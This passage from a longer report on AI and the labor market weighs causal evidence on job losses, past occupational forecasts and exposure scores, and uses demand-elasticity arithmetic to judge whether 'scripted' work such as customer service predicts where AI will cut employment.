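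Jeong didn't enter the two measures in the same regression. They are so weakly correlated that doing so would probably not change the estimates much, but the estimates could still reflect other differences between the jobs. "Better" means better than the earlier trend. Many routine office occupations had been shrinking for years, so they would count as gaining even if they only shrank more slowly. Layoffs at technology companies and higher interest rates may also have hit nonroutine jobs harder in the same period.

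Other evidence suggests the opposite. A 2026 International Labour Organization report, quoted by CFO Dive, describes early changes in hiring and tasks "particularly in occupations heavily reliant on routine cognitive tasks". In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared occupations by Frey and Osborne's old computerization scores and by a newer score based on use of Microsoft's Copilot. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew in occupations where people could make the most use of AI. Employment was weaker in occupations with a moderate or high computerization risk than in those with a low risk.

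The study by Broady and colleagues combines office and physical jobs and covers the whole pandemic, so it doesn't contradict Jeong's result for mental work. Its results are closer to his finding for physical work. Neither study supports using a single routine score to predict where AI will reduce office employment.

### What can be called causal

None of these results establishes that AI caused job losses or isolates the effect of scripting. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". One of their additional checks suggests a link to AI use. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, but those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

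The other check compares workers within the same firm, so the result can't be explained by young workers in exposed jobs being at struggling employers. It shows a decline of about 7% in the most exposed jobs. But when the researchers applied the stricter sample rules from their 2025 version, the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

ProMarket describes a design that the researchers consider causal. They compare industries within the same state and year that employed different mixes of occupations before the pandemic. This removes the effect of anything that affected all industries in a state equally, such as a change in state taxes. But an industry with many programmers may also respond differently from other industries to interest rates or the end of a pandemic boom.

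Feigenbaum and Gross could make a stronger causal claim about telephone operators because cities switched to dial service in different years, whereas ChatGPT became available to almost every American employer on the same day. Companies started using AI at different times, but they chose when, and a company already planning to hire fewer people may have adopted it sooner. The best causal evidence on AI at work comes from experiments and staged rollouts like the one at the software company's support desk, but those mostly measured output, not employment.

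## Using scripting to forecast job losses

People choosing a career need a forecast of job losses before economists have settled how many jobs AI has eliminated, and a measure of scripting might improve that forecast. Economists have predicted job losses from the characteristics of jobs before, and enough time has passed to check their predictions.

### Three earlier forecasts

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were at high risk of moving abroad. He scored occupations from 0 to 100, based on whether the work has to happen in a particular place and whether its quality suffers at a distance. Data entry, programming and call center work all scored high. Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched the scores to census data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between the scores and job growth over the following decade. Of the 26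 most offshorable occupations Ozimek could check, 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs, according to a press report in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019).

Blinder was right that people could do this work from a distance, but employers let Americans do more of it from home. The share of people working at home rose most in the occupations he considered most at risk. Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website for hiring remote freelancers, so the conclusion suited his employer, but the main result rests on census data. Blinder scored jobs by what technology made possible, which poorly predicted how employers would use it.

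In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They labeled 70 of them as automatable or not, identified characteristics that separated the two groups, such as originality and caring for others, and used those characteristics to estimate a probability for every occupation. They put about 47% of American employment at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what computers could do, not how many jobs employers would cut, so the growth in total employment since then doesn't contradict their forecast.

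Their ranking of occupations was more useful than the 47% estimate. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) compared several forecasts with the change in each occupation's share of the workforce between 2010 and 2019. The last column of the table converts the results into a typical error, assuming that occupations' growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

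| Forecast based on | Variation in growth explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The average for all occupations | 0% | 20 points |
| Offshorability (Blinder's scores and a similar index) | 6.5% | 19.3 points |
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 18.5% | 18.1 points |
| Official projections | 25.6% | 17.3 points |
| Official projections plus Frey and Osborne | 33.9% | 16.3 points |

Even the best combination removes less than half of the error. Atalay also fitted these relationships after the fact, so a forecaster in 2010 would have done somewhat worse.

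Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation have a correlation of 0.79 with a measure of how routine each occupation is. This is probably the best evidence that something like scripting can help forecast employment, although it comes from a decade when most automation still used hand-written rules. The most striking case is telemarketing, which Frey and Osborne gave a 99% probability of automation, while the official projection from 2010 was for 7% growth. By 2019 the number of telemarketers had fallen by almost half. But Frey and Osborne may have been right partly by luck, since call blocking and rules against unwanted sales calls also reduced the work.

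Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, compared the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official projections with forecasts that extend each occupation's past growth in a straight line. According to Anthropic, the official projections got the direction right but added little to the straight-line forecasts. Much of the 25.6% in the table therefore probably reflects trends that anyone could have extended. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) also finds that the Bureau usually gets the direction right, but that it underestimates changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, it projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but the number grew by 553%.

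Atalay found that adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the official projections explained another 8.3 percentage points of the variation. Atalay didn't compare the probabilities with past trends alone, but the projections mostly carry those trends forward, so the probabilities probably did add information. Offshorability seems to have added little or nothing. A measure of scripting would also have to add information beyond past trends. Employment of typists and many other clerks has been falling for decades, so a forecaster could correctly predict further losses in scripted office work from that trend alone.

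### Exposure scores and job growth

Anthropic compared its measure of observed exposure with official projections of employment growth for 2024 to 2034. Each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure was associated with 0.6 points less projected growth. Eloundou and colleagues' scores, which don't take actual use into account, showed no such link.

The link between observed exposure and projected job growth is weak. Customer service representatives, at 70.1% exposure, would have 4.2 points less projected growth over ten years than an occupation with no observed exposure, and computer programmers, at 74.5%, would have 4.5 points less. These figures are too close to separate a scripted occupation from an unscripted one. Exposure and projected growth are also both estimates, and they may partly share the same sources, because the Bureau's staff consult research on AI exposure when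 they prepare the projections. Anthropic nevertheless treats the projections as independent confirmation.

Levanon, a labor economist, compared exposure scores with job growth between 2023 and 2025 across 29 groups of white-collar jobs, adjusting for growth in their industries. Eloundou and colleagues' scores had almost no correlation with job growth (0.05). An older index by Felten, Raj and Seamans had a positive correlation (0.28), meaning that more exposed groups grew slightly faster, but with only 29 groups this could easily be chance.

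Levanon thinks "codifiability" predicts job losses better. He defines it as how completely a job can be reduced to a process that someone can specify and check. Customer service representative jobs grew 3.2% a year faster than the average job in 2015–19 but 4.2% a year slower in 2023–25, after the same adjustment. The pattern was similar for bookkeeping clerks, while jobs for managers, engineers and lawyers kept growing. Employment fell for programmers, who write software to someone else's specification, and rose for developers, who design the software themselves.

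Levanon's account is close to the scripting prediction, but codifiability describes what an employer could specify, whether or not anyone has done so. He counts translation as codifiable, for example, although nobody scripts translators' sentences. He also did not assign codifiability scores before looking at the results, so he can fit explanations to them afterwards. When secretaries did better in the later period, he suggested that earlier software had already taken over their codifiable tasks, and he admits that he reached this explanation after seeing the data.

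Levanon's result also conflicts with Jeong's finding that routine office jobs did better than their earlier trend. Jeong used a survey of households and rated tasks for routineness, while Levanon used a survey of employers and mostly compared occupational groups, so their different definitions of routine work may explain part of the disagreement. Levanon expects employment of claims adjusters, benefits specialists and cost estimators to start falling within two to three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects a 5.5% decline for claims adjusters by 2035.

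### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Even an exact list of the tasks AI will take over wouldn't be enough to forecast job losses, because those losses also depend on how the remaining tasks relate to the automated ones.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb analyze jobs using what economists call an O-ring model, in which every task has to go well for the result to be worth anything. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a clerk processes mortgages in five steps and gets each one right 90% of the time, so that all five are right in 59% of cases. AI takes over four of the steps and gets each right 99% of the time. If the clerk improves from 90% to 95% on the remaining step, the share of correct mortgages rises by 4.8 percentage points. Before automation, the same improvement would have added 3.3 points.

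Automation has made the clerk's care more valuable, so the employer has good reason to keep the clerk until AI can do the fifth step too. According to Anthropic's summary of the theory, job losses may appear only once AI has reached every task in a job. Employment in a heavily scripted job could therefore hold up for years and then fall quickly.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how exposure to AI is spread across a job's tasks. Suppose two jobs each consist of five equally long tasks and have an average exposure of 40%. In the first job, AI can do 40% of every task. In the second, it can do two tasks completely and none of the other three. The second worker can spend the freed time on the three tasks AI can't do and become more productive at them, but the first worker has no unexposed tasks to shift time to.

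Hampole and colleagues matched the AI applications that companies developed between 2010 and 2023 to the tasks of their employees. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the company's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. The share rose by about 7.5% when exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. Because companies don't adopt AI at random, the researchers relied on differences in where companies recruit. Some companies had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made adopting AI cheaper for them.

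The companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the job losses. But the data on AI adoption end in 2023 and mostly concern older systems, so the estimates may not apply to language models. For scripted work, it is still useful to distinguish software that affects most of a job, such as a customer service chatbot, from software that affects one small task in many jobs, such as a program that files expense reports. A script that covers a whole shift therefore suggests larger job losses than one that covers a single task.

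In Autor and Thompson's theory, AI's effect on a job depends on whether it removes the expert tasks or the simple ones. Scripted work is mostly simple, so automating it should leave fewer but better-paid workers. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, cite a study of job advertisements in 39 countries that fits the prediction about pay. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

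These theories can make different predictions about a partly scripted job. Take a bank employee who spends half the day answering routine questions about accounts and the other half advising people on loans. Under Gans and Goldfarb's theory, automating the routine questions might eliminate no jobs, while Autor and Thompson's theory suggests fewer jobs at higher pay. Their predictions differ much less for an employee who only answers routine questions, because that job has no other task that could become more valuable.

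### When cheaper service creates jobs

Automation also makes a service cheaper, and customers may then buy more of it. Steele and Cruz write that an occupation can grow in this way if demand responds strongly to price and the technology can't easily replace the people. A simple formula shows how strong the response has to be:

L′/L = (1 − a) × (p′/p)^(−ε)

L is the number of workers before automation and L′ the number afterwards, a is the share of contacts that AI takes over, and p and p′ are the prices of a contact before and after automation. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. The first part of the formula is the share of contacts that people still handle, and the second part is the growth in the number of contacts.

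Suppose AI handles 40% of a call center's contacts at negligible cost, and labor makes up 70% of the center's costs. Costs fall by 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. If the center passes the whole saving on to its clients, p′/p is 0.72.

| ε | Change in contacts | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −40% |
| 0.5 | +18% | −29% |
| 1 | +39% | −17% |
| 1.5 | +64% | −2% |
| 2 | +93% | +16% |

Employment falls unless ε, the elasticity of demand, is at least about 1.6. Demand for help with refunds and billing mistakes is probably much less elastic than that, because cheaper calls don't lead to more billing mistakes. Demand for advice before a purchase may be more elastic, since many shops have never offered it.

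The calculation assumes that AI also takes 40% of the additional contacts. If AI handled all of them, employment would fall by 40% however much demand grew. This is roughly what happened when the shopping platform began answering customers' questions before they bought, and AI did all of the new work.

The formula also treats all contacts as equally long. AI completed 40% of the 1,000 contacts in the earlier example but saved only 20% of the working time. With a at 20% and ε at 0.5, employment falls by 14% instead of 29%.

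An expensive AI system can eliminate more jobs than a cheap one that handles the same share of contacts, because it lowers the price of service less and so creates less new demand. If the AI costs half as much as the labor it replaces, the price falls by only 14%, and employment drops by 35% at an ε of 0.5. However, employers would probably adopt the expensive system more slowly.

Scripting can help to estimate a, but not ε. If ε is 0.5, raising a from 40% to 60% increases the job loss from 29% to 47%. If ε is 2, the same change in a increases a job gain from 16% to 19%. Someone who knew precisely how much of a job AI would take over could therefore still be wrong about whether employment would rise or fall.

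### Current forecasts for customer service

In May 2026 the research firm Forrester predicted that AI would eliminate 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030 (Mitchell, 2026, *AI to wipe out 49% of customer service jobs by 2030*). Forrester expects the largest losses among junior and mid-level staff who handle routine inquiries (Nicastro, *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*). This is close to a forecast based on scripting.

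The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of American customer service representatives will fall by only 5.3%, from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035. It expects total employment to grow by 3.5% over the same period.

Recent losses have been much faster than the official projection. The Daily Herald reports that the United States lost 130,180 customer service jobs (4.8% of the total) between May 2024 and May 2025, almost as many as the Bureau expects the occupation to lose over the next ten years. The Bureau's survey count fell from 2,725,930 to 2,595,750. Simple AI attributed exactly this second figure to CMP Research, so the two counts evidently describe the same jobs. The drop also shows that the decline had not stopped in 2025, although a trade magazine's higher figure seemed to suggest it had.

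The Bureau's projections use a slightly broader count, but the result is similar. The previous projections put the occupation at 2,673,300 jobs in 2034, and it was already below that level in 2025.

The following table shows how far apart the forecasts are, starting from the 2,666,000 jobs in 2025. It applies Forrester's percentage to the United States, although Forrester's forecast may cover a wider area.

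| Assumption | American customer service representatives in 2030 |
|---|---|
| The official decline, spread evenly over ten years | 2.6 million |
| A continued decline of 4.8% a year | 2.1 million |
| Forrester's 49% loss, with no new jobs | 1.4 million |

The middle row extrapolates from a single bad year, and the Bureau's survey isn't designed for precise comparisons over time. The last row overstates Forrester's forecast, because Forrester also expects new jobs in supervising and improving AI systems. Losing 49% of current jobs between May 2026 and the end of 2030 would require a decline of about 14% a year, but in the Gartner survey that Gibson reported, AI-related cuts amounted to only about 3.5% of agents over 18 months. In *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, Forrester calls estimates of job losses "all over the place" and expects many contact centers to miss the projected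 rates of automation.

The official number is probably too small. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes technology will progress about as fast as in the past, and adjusts for new technology only where the evidence is convincing. The Bureau describes the result as what would happen under these assumptions, not as a forecast. Slides from the National Academies describe the Bureau's methods as "not designed for extremely rapid structural change". A reasonable guess for 2030 is therefore well below the official path, but Forrester's figure would require a sharp acceleration.

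Forecasters disagree more about unscripted work. TechInformed reports that the Bureau's new AI exposure categories put both customer service representatives and web developers in the highest group, but the Bureau projects a 5% decline in jobs for the representatives and nearly 4% growth for the developers. It expects demand for AI systems to create work for computer specialists. If the Bureau is right, employment in scripted and unscripted computer work will move in opposite directions. By contrast, *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports forecasts that the most exposed occupations will shrink by 17.2% by 2035, with software developers among those that lose the most. If those forecasts are right, a lack of scripting will have protected developers very little.

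Broader expert forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and they give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must outperform them on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

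The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Combined with the 80% estimate, the experts' median date implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

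These dates don't contradict a large loss of customer service jobs by 2030. The panel's milestone requires AI to match the best surgeons' planning, the best lawyers' advice and the best work in every other such occupation, and AI could do nearly all customer service work decades before that. The dates also don't imply that displacement has to wait until AI costs less than people everywhere, because the panel's definition allows AI to cost more. The dates may also be too late. The panel expected the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, and a model passed three hours while the survey was still open.

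### What a measure of scripting could add

A forecaster could test scripting in the same way that Atalay tested Frey and Osborne's probabilities, by adding it to a forecast that already uses other information:

Job growth = b₀ + b₁ × past trend + b₂ × exposure + b₃ × scripting

The forecaster would measure scripting as the share of working time that an employer's script covered before late 2022. They would estimate the four numbers using data from some years, then use them to predict job losses in later years. If including scripting doesn't reduce the prediction errors, it adds nothing to the forecast, even if scripted jobs are disappearing.

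Scripting is most likely to help predict the order in which AI automates tasks within text-based work. Suppose an insurer receives as many emails about changing an address as about choosing a policy, and pays the same staff to answer both. If mistakes cost about the same, it is reasonable to expect AI to take over the scripted address changes first. The other emails may follow soon after, because the insurer can write instructions for them in days or weeks. Differences between occupations in pay, volume and ease of checking can easily outweigh the effect of scripting.

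Scripting could also help estimate how much of a job AI will take over. Suppose a script covers 70% of one agent's time and 30% of another's, and AI can do 80% of the scripted work but none of the rest. AI then takes over 56% of the first job and 24% of the second. With the same costs as before and an ε of 0.5, employment falls by 44% in the first job and 17% in the second.

But models can already do a good deal of unscripted work. If AI could also do half of the unscripted part, it would do 71% of the first job and 59% of the second, and the gap between them would shrink from 32 percentage points to 12. Scripting will therefore become less useful for forecasting as models improve, and it would become useless if they did both kinds of work equally well. For now, a forecaster could use the scripted share as a first estimate, then compare it with the share of working time that AI saves in similar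 jobs.

For other questions, scripting adds little or nothing. It doesn't help predict how much more service customers will buy when the price falls, or whether a company will move the work abroad before automating it. It is also little use for forecasting how many cooks or airline pilots there will be in 2035. In physical jobs like cooking, the cost and dexterity of robots matter far more than the wording of a procedure. Where a mistake could kill someone, as in flying, liability and licensing can keep people in a job that AI could do.
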